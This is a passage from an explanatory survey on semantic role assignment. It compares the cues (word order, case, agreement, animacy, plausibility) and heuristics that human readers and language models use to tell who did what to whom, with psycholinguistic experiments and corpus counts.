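# Do language models track who did what to whom, or lean on shallow cues?

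## Agents, patients and the cues that tell them apart

The agent of an event is the participant who performs the action, and the patient is the one it is done to. In "The doctor warned the client", the doctor is the agent and the client is the patient. Linguists call these parts semantic roles (many papers say "thematic roles"), and role assignment means deciding which participant has which role. The Indian grammarian Pāṇini, who wrote some time between the seventh and fourth centuries BCE, already had rules for how a verb relates to the nouns around it, including the relations of agent, instrument and destination. Much of what people ask of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, requires role assignment. A model that summarises a court judgment or a quarrel between colleagues has to track who did what to whom, because a summary that swaps the two names is false but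 reads just as smoothly.

Agents and patients are hard to define exactly. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2023) describes the agent as "the volitional causer of an event", so it needs a separate role for the wind, which causes events but has no intentions. Because many agents lack some of the expected properties, some linguists prefer the idea of a "proto-agent", in which a participant is more agent-like the more it acts on purpose, causes a change in something else, is sentient, or moves. A "proto-patient" undergoes change, is affected by another participant, or stays still. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) gave its annotators a rougher definition that is good enough for practical purposes: an agent initiates an action, while a patient undergoes one and often changes as a result. Most tests of role assignment use verbs like "bite", "warn"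 and "punch", for which it is clear which participant is the agent and which is the patient.

### Semantic roles and grammatical roles

A noun also has a grammatical role, such as subject or object. The subject of a plain active sentence is usually the agent, so the two are easy to confuse, but in a passive sentence the subject can be the patient. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* In "The tiger punched the panther", the tiger is both subject and agent. In "The tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is still the subject but is now the patient. "The panther was punched by the tiger" has a different subject from the first sentence but describes the same event.

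Even in the active voice, the subject is not always the agent. Jurafsky and Martin's examples with "break" include "John broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". The subject is an agent in the first, an instrument in the second and the thing that breaks in the third. Semantic roles are useful because they stay the same when the grammar changes. If a document reports that Company A acquired Company B, a reader should be able to answer "Was Company B acquired?" even if the document never uses the passive.

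### The cues

A cue is any feature of a sentence that helps identify the agent. Languages differ in which cues they offer and in each cue's validity, which is how often the cue is present multiplied by how often it indicates the correct agent when present.

English relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who bit whom. Many other languages also tend to name the agent early. *The Alignment of Agent-First Preferences with Visual Event Representations* notes that subjects and agents come before objects and patients in the dominant orders of the world's languages, whether the verb comes first, as in Arabic, or in the middle, as in English.

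German word order is freer because German has case marking, a change in a noun or its article that shows the noun's grammatical role. Word for word, "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" is "the client warns the doctor", but it means that the doctor warns the client, because case overrules word order. The article "der" puts the doctor in the nominative, the case of subjects. The article "den" puts the client in the accusative, the case of direct objects here, and the final "-n" of "Kunden" confirms it. To say that the client warns the doctor, a German speaker would use "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt" or, with the object first, "Den Arzt warnt der Kunde". The example comes from *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?* (Reinig and Markert, 2023), which presents a large set of test sentences built on this principle.

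Case doesn't always distinguish the agent from the patient, though. Among the articles in Reinig and Markert's sentences, only the masculine singular ones change between nominative and accusative. Feminine articles, feminine nouns and proper names look the same in both. "Die Lehrerin warnt die Autorin" ("The teacher warns the author", both women) therefore carries no case information, and a reader has to rely on word order or context. English has kept case only in pronouns such as "he" and "him".

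Verb agreement can sometimes identify the subject when the articles don't. A verb matches its subject in number, so when one noun is singular and the other plural, the verb's form shows which is the subject. In "Die Autorinnen empfiehlt die Ministerin", both articles are "die", but "empfiehlt" (recommends) is singular and "Autorinnen" (authors) is plural, so the minister must be the one recommending. With the plural verb "empfehlen", the sentence means that the authors recommend the minister. Agreement doesn't help when both nouns are singular.

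Case and agreement identify the subject, but a reader also needs voice marking to tell whether the subject is the agent. The English passive needs a form of "be" (or "get") and a participle such as "bitten", and if the speaker names the agent, it usually appears in a phrase with "by". Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, a review of research on shortcuts in comprehension, gives a German pair that illustrates the need for both kinds of information. "Den Braten hat der Koch ruiniert" ("the cook ruined the roast") is active, with the object first. "Der Braten wurde vom Koch ruiniert" ("the roast was ruined by the cook") is passive and describes the same event, but here the roast is in the nominative, so a rule that equates nominative with agent would wrongly identify the roast as the agent. Both are patient-first sentences, meaning that they name the patient before the agent, but the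 first does so by fronting the object and the second by using the passive.

Two further cues come from what the words mean. One is animacy, whether a noun refers to something living. Living things act more often than objects do, so "chef" is more likely than "onion" to be the agent, even without the sentence. The other is the plausibility of the whole event. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, observe that the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" are enough for a reader to guess what happened. Yet English speakers also understand the absurd sentence "The onion chopped the chef", which they can do only by using word order.

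Plausibility doesn't always help a reader work out who did what to whom. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia*, a review of research on language loss after brain damage, contrasts a boy eating an apple with a man hugging a woman. An apple cannot eat a boy, so a reader can assign the roles from general knowledge even without following the grammar. But the woman could just as plausibly hug the man, so only grammar shows who the agent is. Sentences like this, whose participants could plausibly swap roles, are called reversible. A sentence about a dog biting a man falls in between. Either could bite the other, so animacy doesn't identify the agent, but readers know that the dog is more likely to bite.

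### Three strategies and four sentences

A reader, human or machine, can identify the agent of a sentence from its structure, by combining word order, case, agreement and voice as the grammar of the language requires. The reader can also use a heuristic, a simple rule that works in most cases and takes less effort than a full analysis. The first-noun heuristic treats the first participant named as the agent. The plausibility heuristic treats the likelier doer as the agent, regardless of the grammar. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira proposed both as explanations of human error, calling them the "noun-verb-noun" and "semantic-plausibility" strategies. *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences* (Stella and Engelhardt, 2022) works through the mistakes each should cause.

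| Sentence | Structure | First-noun heuristic | Plausibility heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | dog |
| The man was bitten by the dog | dog | man (wrong) | dog |
| The man bit the dog | man | man | dog (wrong) |
| The dog was bitten by the man | man | dog (wrong) | dog (wrong) |

*Who did the biting, according to each strategy.*

A correct answer about who bit whom in "The dog bit the man" tells us almost nothing about how the reader reached it, because every strategy produces that answer. A reader who relies on the first noun gets "The man was bitten by the dog" wrong, and one who relies on plausibility gets "The man bit the dog" wrong. Both heuristics fail on "The dog was bitten by the man", so only a reader who uses structure gets all four sentences right. In every cue-conflict test, the researcher finds or builds sentences in which the cues point to different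 participants, and then looks at which participant the reader chooses.

A total score hides most of these differences, because each heuristic gets two of the four sentences right, the same as random guessing does on average. The pattern of errors distinguishes them. Readers may also mix strategies. Someone who usually analyses the grammar but sometimes takes the first noun as the agent will misread some passives but never the actives. Someone who sometimes relies on plausibility instead will make errors on the two sentences in which the man bites the dog. A reader who does both should make the most errors on "The dog was bitten by the man", which both heuristics get wrong.

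Passing all four sentences does not prove a full command of structure. A reader could pass by using a crude rule, "choose the noun after 'by' if there is one, otherwise the first noun", which would make the gate the biter in "The dog by the gate bit the man". This is a good reason to test many constructions and not just simple actives and passives. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* objects to the heuristics themselves, arguing that a reader who wrongly makes the first noun the agent must still have identified it as the subject, and the other noun as an object, or there would be no meaning to get wrong. On this view, no one reads without structure, and the heuristics are idealisations. The objection seems fair as a point about how the mind works, but it doesn't affect the table, which concerns only the answers.

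The German example, "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt", isolates case in the same way. Under the first-noun heuristic the client is the agent, but the case marking shows that the doctor is. Plausibility is little help here, since doctors and clients can warn each other.

### What a language model is

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08 after "So long and thanks for". Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a German word often breaks into several. During pretraining, the main phase of training, the model predicts each successive word of an enormous collection of text. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts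 the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make the right word more probable next time. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and reason through problems.

Pretraining doesn't label agents, so a model learns about roles only because this helps it predict words, and a shortcut can help too. *Do two and three year old children use an incremental first-NP-as-agent bias* sets out a parallel argument for children: they hear far more active sentences than passives, so a child who keeps predicting what comes next may well learn to expect an agent first. Actives also outnumber passives in English text, so a model trained on it may learn the same expectation.

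Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer revises the vectors, and the numbers inside the network while it handles a particular sentence are its activations. Information moves between words through attention heads, small components that sit side by side within each layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a head as computing a weighted sum. For the word at position i, the head scores each word j that it can draw on:

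score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here qᵢ is a "query" vector made from word i, kⱼ is a "key" vector made from word j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average the "value" vectors, which carry the content. Different heads can serve different purposes. One might link an object to its verb, and another might link a pronoun to the person it stands for.

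The direction in which a model reads affects where it can represent a word's role. Most chatbots run on left-to-right models, in which a word's vectors can draw only on that word and the words before it. When such a model computes its vectors for "dog" in "The dog was bitten by the man", it has not yet reached "was bitten", so only the vectors of later words can record that the dog was bitten. BERT, an older model used in many experiments, predicts missing words from the context on both sides, so its vectors for "dog" can also draw on "was bitten".

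### Three ways to examine a model

The obvious way is to ask: give the model a sentence and the question "Who did the biting?", and mark the answer.

A researcher can also leave out the question and measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in its context. In base 2, a word with probability 0.44 has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits, and one with probability 0.08 about 3.6 bits. After "Den Kunden warnt", the German sentence still needs a subject, so "der" should have a much lower surprisal than "den". If a model had taken the client for the subject, "den" would have the lower surprisal.

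The last way is to read the model's activations, often by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the sentence from these internal numbers. Papadimitriou and colleagues, for instance, ran sentences through a model, collected the vector for each noun at each layer, and trained a separate probe per layer to tell subjects from objects. A probe that has only learned that chefs tend to be subjects will score well on ordinary text, so they also tested sentences like "The onion chopped the chef".

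A model may succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. To answer a question, it has to interpret the question as well as the sentence, and Denning and colleagues point out that it may fail because it misinterprets a word like "agent" in the prompt. It may also answer correctly by using a heuristic or a memorised pattern, without a general grasp of roles. Measuring surprisal requires no question, but it shows only how strongly a model predicts a word. A model may predict "der" after "Den Kunden warnt" and still name the wrong person when asked who gave the warning. A probe may find information that the model never uses when it writes, or miss information stored in a form too complicated for a small classifier to extract. To find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

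Access also limits the choice. Reading a model's activations requires its weights, which the companies behind many of the strongest models keep private. Outsiders can only prompt these models, so public research on internals relies on models with open weights, which are often small and several years old.

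## Experiments with people: which cues speakers of different languages trust

Psychologists ran cue-conflict tests on people long before anyone ran them on language models. Many of these experiments grew out of the Competition Model, a theory of sentence understanding that Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney developed around 1980. According to this theory, listeners weigh word order, verb endings, animacy and other cues all at once, rather than working out the grammar first and consulting the meaning afterwards. Each cue supports one noun or the other, and listeners take the noun with more support to be the agent.

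A cue's strength determines how much support it gives, and this strength differs between languages. MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl (1984), in *Cue validity and sentence interpretation in English, German, and Italian*, treat a rule of grammar as a cue whose strength is close to the maximum, so they draw no sharp line between rules and tendencies. Their main hypothesis is that a cue's strength in people's minds follows from its validity in the language. If so, a researcher who counts how often each cue is present and correct should be able to predict which cues adults will trust and which ones children will learn first. MacWhinney had already found a similar relationship in Hungarian, where the validity of 13 rules governing sound changes in words had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the order in which children acquired them.

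### Measuring a cue

Kempe and MacWhinney (1999), in *Processing of Morphological and Semantic Cues in Russian and German*, relate a cue's strength to its availability (how often it is present and usable), reliability (how often it is then right) and cost. Validity is availability multiplied by reliability. Cost depends on how easy the cue is to notice and how much a listener has to hold in memory to use it. German verb agreement probably has a high cost, because the listener has to match the verb's ending with a noun whose plural may add "-s", "-en", "-er" or "-e", change its vowel, or look just like the singular.

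Overall validity can mislead, because in most sentences the cues agree and it makes no difference which one a listener follows. When cues disagree, the useful measure is conflict validity, which is the share of a cue's disagreements with other cues in which it indicates the right agent.

In an invented corpus of 100 clauses, word order is present in every clause and the first noun is the agent in 86, so word order has an availability of 1, a reliability of 0.86 and a validity of 0.86. Case marking is present in 60 clauses and always right, so it has an availability of 0.60, a reliability of 1 and a validity of 0.60. Case marking is present in 10 of the 14 clauses where word order gives the wrong agent.

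| | Order right | Order wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case present (always right) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Case absent | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

*An invented corpus in which the more valid cue loses every conflict.*

Word order and case disagree in only 10 clauses, and case is right in all 10. Case therefore has a conflict validity of 1 and order has 0, even though order has the higher overall validity. A listener who always follows order gets 86 clauses right, while one who follows case wherever it appears and order elsewhere gets 96.

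A learner could come to prefer case simply by weighing errors more heavily than successes. MacWhinney and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of children learning word forms, in which each correct use of a cue added 0.1 to its strength and each incorrect use subtracted 0.2. Over the invented corpus, word order would gain 8.6 and lose 2.8, ending at 5.8. Case would gain 6.0 and lose nothing, ending slightly stronger. The result depends on the size of the penalty, for which there was no empirical test at the time. If each error subtracted only 0.1, word order would end at 7.2 and case at 6.0.

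When cues conflict, listeners' choices also fit a multiplicative rule, according to Kempe and MacWhinney. In a simple version, you multiply the support that every cue gives each noun, then take each noun's product as a share of the total. Suppose order favours the first noun by 0.86 to 0.14, while case favours the second by 0.99 to 0.01. The products are 0.0086 for the first noun and 0.1386 for the second, so listeners should follow case, the stronger cue, and choose the second noun about 94% of the time. Several weaker cues together can reduce the effect of a strong one. If plausibility also favours the first noun, by 0.8 to 0.2, the second noun's share drops to 80%.

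### English, Italian and German in 1984

MacWhinney and colleagues tested 68 adults, most of them university students: 24 English speakers from the Denver area, 24 Italian speakers in Rome and 20 German speakers in Regensburg. An experimenter read out sentences made of two nouns and a verb, and after each one the participant said which noun was the actor.

The sentences varied in four ways, with three settings for each:

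- **Word order:** the verb came between the nouns, before both or after both.
- **Agreement:** the verb matched only the first noun, only the second, or both.
- **Animacy:** both nouns were animals, or only the first was, or only the second.
- **Stress:** the speaker emphasised the first noun, the second, or neither.

Crossing them gives 81 combinations, and each participant heard one sentence for each. Many sentences were odd and some were ungrammatical, such as "The eraser the pig chases" and "Licks the cow the goat". The researchers combined nouns and verbs at random, differently for each participant, so that an occasional plausible pairing could not distort the results. They used English verb forms like "is kicking" and "are kicking" because the "-s" of "kicks" is much harder to hear than an Italian verb ending.

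The researchers used only feminine nouns in the German sentences, so there was no usable case marking. In pilot work, clear case marking had completely determined German speakers' answers, which left nothing to study. The experiment therefore measured what German speakers do without their best cue.

The theory predicted that English speakers would rely heavily on word order, which is nearly always present and correct as a cue. Word order is much less helpful in Italian, because all six arrangements of subject, verb and object occur in conversation and speakers leave out up to 70% of subjects in informal talk. Italian verb endings are distinct and informative, so the theory predicted that Italian speakers would rely on subject-verb agreement.

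| | English | Italian | German (no case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First noun chosen, all sentences | 39% | about 55% | about 62% |
| Variance explained by word order | 50% | 1.4% | not significant |
| Variance explained by agreement | 0.9% | 54% | 10.4% |
| Variance explained by animacy | 1.0% | 4.2% | 20.2% |

*Results from MacWhinney and colleagues. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in answers that the cue accounts for.*

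English speakers chose the first noun when the verb was in the middle, but tended to choose the second when the verb came first or last. For example, they took the pig to be chasing the eraser, and the goat to be licking the cow. This pattern explains the figure of 39%, which looks strange for a language that supposedly relies on word order. English speakers seem to have learned that the agent comes just before the verb and the patient just after it, which is a subtler rule than the first-noun heuristic. The two rules give the same answer in ordinary English sentences, so only sentences with unusual word order could distinguish them. German speakers, by contrast, mildly preferred the first noun wherever the verb appeared.

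Given "The pencil are kicking the cows", English speakers chose the pencil as the one doing the kicking, despite the plural verb and the fact that pencils don't kick. Italians who heard the equivalent sentence chose the cows. When agreement didn't distinguish the nouns and the verb came between them, English speakers chose the first noun as the one doing the action 93% of the time and Italians 73%. Italians chose the first noun in 85% of these sentences when neither noun had special stress, but in well below 70% when either one did. Stress made no significant difference in English, and in German it lowered the choice of the first noun from 65% to 60%.

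Agreement shifted German speakers' choices by roughly 15 percentage points, but animacy accounted for nearly twice as much of the variance. MacWhinney and colleagues correctly predicted that Germans would use agreement less than Italians do and animacy more than English speakers do. It is harder to credit their theory with predicting that animacy would outrank agreement, because the paper doesn't give the cue validity figures needed to derive that ranking. They based most of their predictions on descriptions of the three grammars, with only a few text counts. The experiment is strong evidence that speakers of closely related languages use cues differently, but weaker evidence that a single formula predicts the size of those differences.

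### Case in Russian and German

Kempe and MacWhinney counted the cues in 250 active sentences per language from novels, newspaper editorials and children's books. Russian and German have the same cues to which noun is the agent, and the cues are about equally reliable. Case and agreement were always right when they distinguished the nouns, and the first noun was the agent in 83% of the Russian sentences and 85% of the German ones. The languages differ in how often the cues are available. The first noun was clearly marked as nominative in 78% of the Russian sentences and 45% of the German ones, and 2.5% of the Russian sentences lacked both case and agreement information, compared with 22% of the German ones.

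The difference comes from where each language loses the distinction between nominative and accusative. German keeps it only in the masculine singular. Russian loses it mainly in inanimate nouns, so a Russian sentence tends to be ambiguous only if both its nouns are inanimate, which is rare in transitive sentences.

This let the researchers separate availability from reliability. Participants listened to a sentence while looking at pictures of its two nouns, and chose the agent as fast as they could, even before the sentence ended if they felt sure. Case marking sped up Russian speakers more than German speakers. Animacy affected reaction times in German but not in Russian. People who can nearly always rely on case apparently gain more from it and need other information less. Earlier, untimed experiments had suggested that reliability mainly determines which noun people finally choose. The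 reaction times suggest that how often a cue is available also matters while people are still deciding.

Kempe and MacWhinney also simulated the experiment with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence step by step. The network reproduced the main differences between the Russian and German reaction times. This suggests that the statistics of cues could produce such differences without a separate mechanism for grammar, though it doesn't prove that people work the same way.

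### What later work confirmed and disputed

By 1999, researchers had used the "who did it?" task in more than a dozen languages, including Hungarian, Japanese, Hebrew and Warlpiri, an Australian language. Bates, Devescovi and D'Amico (1999) review the results in *Processing Complex Sentences*. Speakers of Serbo-Croatian relied most on case, then on agreement, then on meaning, and least on word order. Chinese speakers relied most on passive marking, then on meaning, then on word order. In each language, the most valid cues tended to be the first that children used and the last that people lost after brain injury. People were also most likely to carry these cues over into a second language.

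Critics objected that asking people to name the agent encourages conscious strategies. This worry applies to the 1984 procedure, since the experimenters told participants beforehand which features would vary. Bates and colleagues reply that a strategy is no problem if people also use it in everyday life, and point out that the same patterns appear in other tasks, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical.

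Critics also questioned the use of ungrammatical sentences, because a listener who has just heard "Licks the cow the goat" may stop treating any of the sentences normally. The best answer comes from Hungarian, where MacWhinney and Csaba Pléh ran two versions of an experiment. The sentences without case marking were all ungrammatical in one version and all grammatical in the other, and the results were the same.

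Bates and colleagues tested whether people use cues as shortcuts only in very simple sentences and parse longer ones properly. In sentences such as "The boy saw the woman that the man is hitting", English speakers still relied on word order and Italian speakers on agreement, with or without time pressure. English speakers also had more difficulty than Italian speakers with unusual word orders and with clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence. Bates and colleagues suggest that this may be because English speakers depend so much on word order.

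Some evidence fits the theory less well. MacWhinney and colleagues mention a study in which native German speakers who also spoke English ignored the case of relative pronouns, the words for "who" and "which", and relied on word meanings to interpret the clauses. Case is a highly valid cue in German, so the theory predicts that they would use it. The pronoun's distance from the noun it refers to may have made the cue too hard to use, but if researchers can invoke difficulty whenever people ignore a valid cue, they need an independent way to measure it.

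Researchers also disagree about whether cues affect comprehension directly. On some accounts, certain properties of nouns have special status, perhaps because readers process them first. Others hold that cues matter only because readers have learned which roles they go with and form expectations accordingly. *A Rational Model of Incremental Argument Interpretation* turns the second idea into a model of simple Swedish sentences. The model predicts how much difficulty each part of a sentence should cause, and the researchers compared its predictions with people's reading times. This resembles measuring a language model's surprisal, except that the measurements come from people.

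### When people misread plain sentences

The Competition Model experiments often had no right answer, because grammar doesn't determine who is licking whom in "Licks the cow the goat". Ferreira's 2003 experiments used ordinary English sentences with only one correct reading, and people still made mistakes. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) summarise these experiments in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*. Participants heard actives, passives, and sentences such as "It was the man that the dog bit", which puts the patient first without being passive. The sentences described likely events (a dog biting a man), unlikely ones (a man biting a dog), absurd ones (cheese eating a mouse), and events that would also be plausible with the roles reversed (a woman visiting a man). After each sentence, the participant named either the "do-er" or the one "acted on".

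People were less accurate on implausible passives than on plausible ones, but plausibility made no difference with actives. This fits the four dog-and-man sentences of the previous section if the first-noun heuristic carries more weight than plausibility. In the implausible active, grammar and word order together outweigh plausibility, but in the implausible passive both heuristics conflict with grammar. Ferreira's modelling also needed both heuristics, with word order weighted more heavily. Most answers were still correct, so she assumed that people also do a full grammatical analysis, which usually determines their answer.

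This is the "good-enough" account of comprehension. Readers analyze the grammar and apply heuristics at the same time. They sometimes settle for the heuristic answer, which is good enough for most everyday purposes, even when it does not match the sentence.

Christianson and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 24 of Ferreira's sentences and analysed the answers of 72 people. Participants heard a sentence such as "The angler was caught by the fish", then saw "Catcher = fish?" and pressed yes or no. They were right on 88% of plausible sentences and 79% of implausible ones, and on 86% of actives and 80% of passives. They were also right on 88% of the filler sentences, which were included to disguise the experiment's purpose. So a good part of the error came from ordinary inattention or trouble with the odd question format, and implausibility added about nine percentage points to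 the error rate. Ferreira had found that implausibility reduced accuracy especially on passives. That interaction was not statistically significant here, so the repeat supports each effect separately but not the claim that they compound.

### Misreading or sensible correction

The noisy-channel account, which Gibson and colleagues put forward in 2013, treats some of these answers as reasonable inferences. Speakers make slips, rooms are loud and attention wanders, so the sentence that reaches a listener may not be the one the speaker intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

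P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

The left side is the probability that the speaker meant a certain sentence, given what the listener perceived. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intended) is the prior, the probability that someone would want to say that sentence, which is low for absurd meanings and for rare grammatical structures. P(perceived | intended) is the probability that the intended sentence would reach the listener as the perceived one, perhaps with a word missing.

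Suppose you hear "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the candle received the daughter. The speaker may have meant that, or may have meant "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped the "to". Using invented numbers, assume that the sensible message is 100 times as likely as the absurd one before you hear the sentence, and that a sentence comes through intact with probability 0.95 and loses its "to" with probability 0.01. The literal reading scores 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, and the sensible one scores 100 × 0.01 = 1.00. Dividing each score by the total shows that the two readings are almost equally likely, at 49% for the literal one and 51% for the sensible one.

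Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, report that Gibson and colleagues' participants gave the literal answer to sentences like this about half the time. The figure was about 60% for the reverse kind, such as "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the slip would be an extra "to", and nearly 100% for plausible versions.

The same arithmetic explains why Gibson and colleagues found hardly any such errors with "The ball kicked the girl". A speaker who meant "The ball was kicked by the girl" would have to drop both "was" and "by" to say this. If each omission has a probability of 0.01 and the two are independent, the sensible reading scores 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and the literal one 0.95, which gives the sensible reading a share of about 1%.

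People's corrections also depend on where a sentence comes from. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which listeners corrected the candle sentence more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. The accent made no difference for actives and passives, which take two changes to correct. In another experiment, readers who had learned to expect swapped words from seeing many such sentences were more likely to read "the oven cleaned the grandmother" as "the grandmother cleaned the oven".

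German provides a sharper test because swapping two articles can reverse the roles. "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means that the lettuce has watered the gardener. If "den" and "der" are swapped, the gardener has watered the lettuce. Bader and Meng showed sentences like these to 48 native speakers and asked questions such as "Did the gardener water someone or something?" Accuracy was 99.2% for plausible subject-first sentences, 95.5% for plausible object-first sentences, and roughly 73% for implausible object-first sentences, even though every article was clearly marked for case.

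In the 1984 pilot work, by contrast, German speakers always followed clear case marking. Case seems to easily outweigh word order alone. But when word order and plausibility both conflict with case, speakers go against case about a quarter of the time, much as in the multiplicative example above.

Bader and Meng's participants rarely misread implausible passives such as "Der Kapitän wurde vom Felsen übersehen" ("The captain was overlooked by the rock"). The first-noun and plausibility heuristics both make the captain the agent here, just as they make the gardener the agent in the lettuce sentence, so people who simply followed them would misread both sentences. The noisy-channel account can explain why the passive is different. Swapping two articles turns the lettuce sentence into a sensible one with the far more common subject-first order. Repairing the passive requires swapping "der" with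 "vom" ("by the"), words of different types that speakers seldom confuse, and the result has a very rare order with the "by" phrase first.

The prior also seems to matter, since people reinterpreted more of the object-first sentences when implausible sentences were rare in the experiment. But when Bader and Meng asked people to correct implausible sentences, the participants often swapped the nouns, a repair they had apparently not considered when answering questions. So how people correct a sentence depends partly on what they think the task is.

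### Does the error happen in reading or in answering?

The findings on passives conflict. Ferreira and Christianson's group found errors, while Gibson's group and Bader and Meng found few. One likely reason is that the tasks placed different demands on memory. Bader and Meng left each sentence on the screen until the participant had answered, whereas participants in the earlier experiments heard it once and then had to recall who did what. Some researchers conclude that people understand the passive correctly but go wrong afterwards, when they have to recall the agent and name it. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, likewise argues that comprehension can be good while the later judgement is only "good enough". Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, instead attributes the errors to comprehension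 itself, during which the literal meaning competes with the plausible one.

One result from Christianson and colleagues favours the first view. Voice and plausibility affected answers to "Catcher = fish?" but had no significant effect on answers to the matching question about the "catchee". A listener who had swapped the roles should get both questions wrong. If only one answer is affected, something about answering that question is probably part of the cause. The comparison is imperfect, though, because "catchee" is an odd word and people did worse on those questions overall.

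Other experiments test understanding without asking a question. Someone who has misread "The dog was bitten by the man" should have trouble with a following sentence that makes sense only if the man did the biting. These experiments suggest that readers take the same meaning from passives as from actives. People also read passives at least as fast as actives, and faster in some experiments, but they make more errors on the questions that follow.

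On the other hand, Christianson and colleagues had participants describe a drawing after each question. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just processed, and these participants produced more passives after both plausible passives and implausible actives, as if hearing "The fish caught the angler" had led them to reconstruct it as "The fish was caught by the angler". But the drawing came after the question, so they might have reconstructed the sentence while answering.

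Recordings of brain activity avoid that problem. When people read "The hearty meal was devouring the kids", their brains respond about 600 milliseconds after the verb in a way more typical of a grammatical error than of a strange meaning. This suggests that they notice how well meals, devouring and kids fit together, and so take the verb form to be the mistake. Christianson and colleagues cite this as support for the view that people process grammar and meaning by separate routes. It is good evidence that plausibility competes with grammar early on, but it doesn't show that plausibility overrides grammar, and most of the errors people make with passives may well arise later.

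### A fair standard for models

People in these experiments sensibly use both animacy and word order to find the agent, so a model shouldn't fail a test just for using them. When a German speaker hears two feminine nouns and a verb that fits either, case and agreement don't identify the agent, but animacy is a good guide. Giving cues the wrong weight for the language would count against a model, for example if it followed word order in German when the articles clearly mark the other noun as the agent.

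A model must therefore be compared with speakers of the language it is tested in, on the same sentences and with the same kind of question. A model trained mostly on English might weigh cues in German as if it were English, as second-language learners often do with their first language, and English test sentences would not reveal this. The comparison should also account for whether people can reread the sentence, because hearing it once makes the task harder than it is for a model that has the text in its context.

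Human performance and grammatical correctness are separate standards. A model that got 73% of Bader and Meng's implausible object-first sentences right would match native speakers and still name the wrong agent in about a quarter of them. It would do well as a model of human reading but would not be accurate enough for someone who needs to know what a document says.

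## Counts from real text: how often grammar is needed to tell who acted

Experimenters build sentences in which the cues conflict, so their results don't show how often cues conflict in ordinary text. A reader who relies on plausibility will do badly on sentences like "The man bit the dog" but might do very well on a newspaper. Linguists have counted how often the words alone show who acted, which determines how well that reader does. They have also counted how often the patient comes first, which matters for a reader who assumes the first noun is the agent.

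### Guessing the agent from three words

In *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2023) took clauses from a grammatically annotated collection of English web text. They kept clauses whose verb had exactly one subject and one object, and reduced each to the verb and the two main nouns. Participants saw the verb, then the nouns in random order, and clicked on the "do-er" of the action. In the practice example, "chewed bone dog", the answer was the dog, because dogs chew bones.

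Across four versions of the experiment, English speakers picked the original subject about 89% of the time. At least 94% of people got the median clause right. On about 5% of clauses, fewer than half did, which means the words suggested the wrong noun.

The Russian version used 500 clauses and 79 native speakers. The researchers put every noun in the nominative and every verb in the infinitive, so that the endings didn't show who acted. Accuracy was about 87%, not significantly different from the English figure. There was little sign that Russian speakers use more word combinations that are ambiguous without case, even though they can rely on it.

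The study's question about the "do-er" is odd for sentences like "shops have owners", whose subjects don't do anything. Mahowald and colleagues therefore also ran versions in which people wrote a sentence by placing the nouns around the verb. English speakers restored the nouns' original roles 86% of the time and Russian speakers 88%, so the odd question doesn't explain the results.

Animacy made a large difference. Of the 1,090 English clauses, 436 had an animate subject and an inanimate object ("guys cooked food"), and people did best on these. They did worst on the 48 with an inanimate subject and an animate object. Another 518 had two inanimate nouns and 88 had two animate ones, and the animate pairs were harder. "Petrarch greets Laura" makes just as much sense with the names swapped, but a camera is much more likely to require a reboot than the reverse.

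### The same test for a classifier

To cover more languages, Mahowald and colleagues trained small neural networks on clauses from 30 languages in eight families. Each network received a verb and two nouns, with the nouns in random order, and learned to predict which noun was the subject. Each word was represented by a fastText vector, a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia. Accuracy on new clauses ranged from 65% on one Chinese collection to 99% on a Hungarian one, with a median of 87%. The low Chinese scores may come from the vectors, which suit Chinese characters poorly.

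The networks' accuracy is close to the human figure of 87% to 89% partly by coincidence, because the networks had more information than the people did. FastText has vectors for words as they appear in text, not for their dictionary forms, so the networks' input included case endings. In Hungarian or Russian, a network could use both meaning and case, and lacked only word order. Accuracy averaged 89% in languages that mark case on subjects and direct objects, and 82% in the others.

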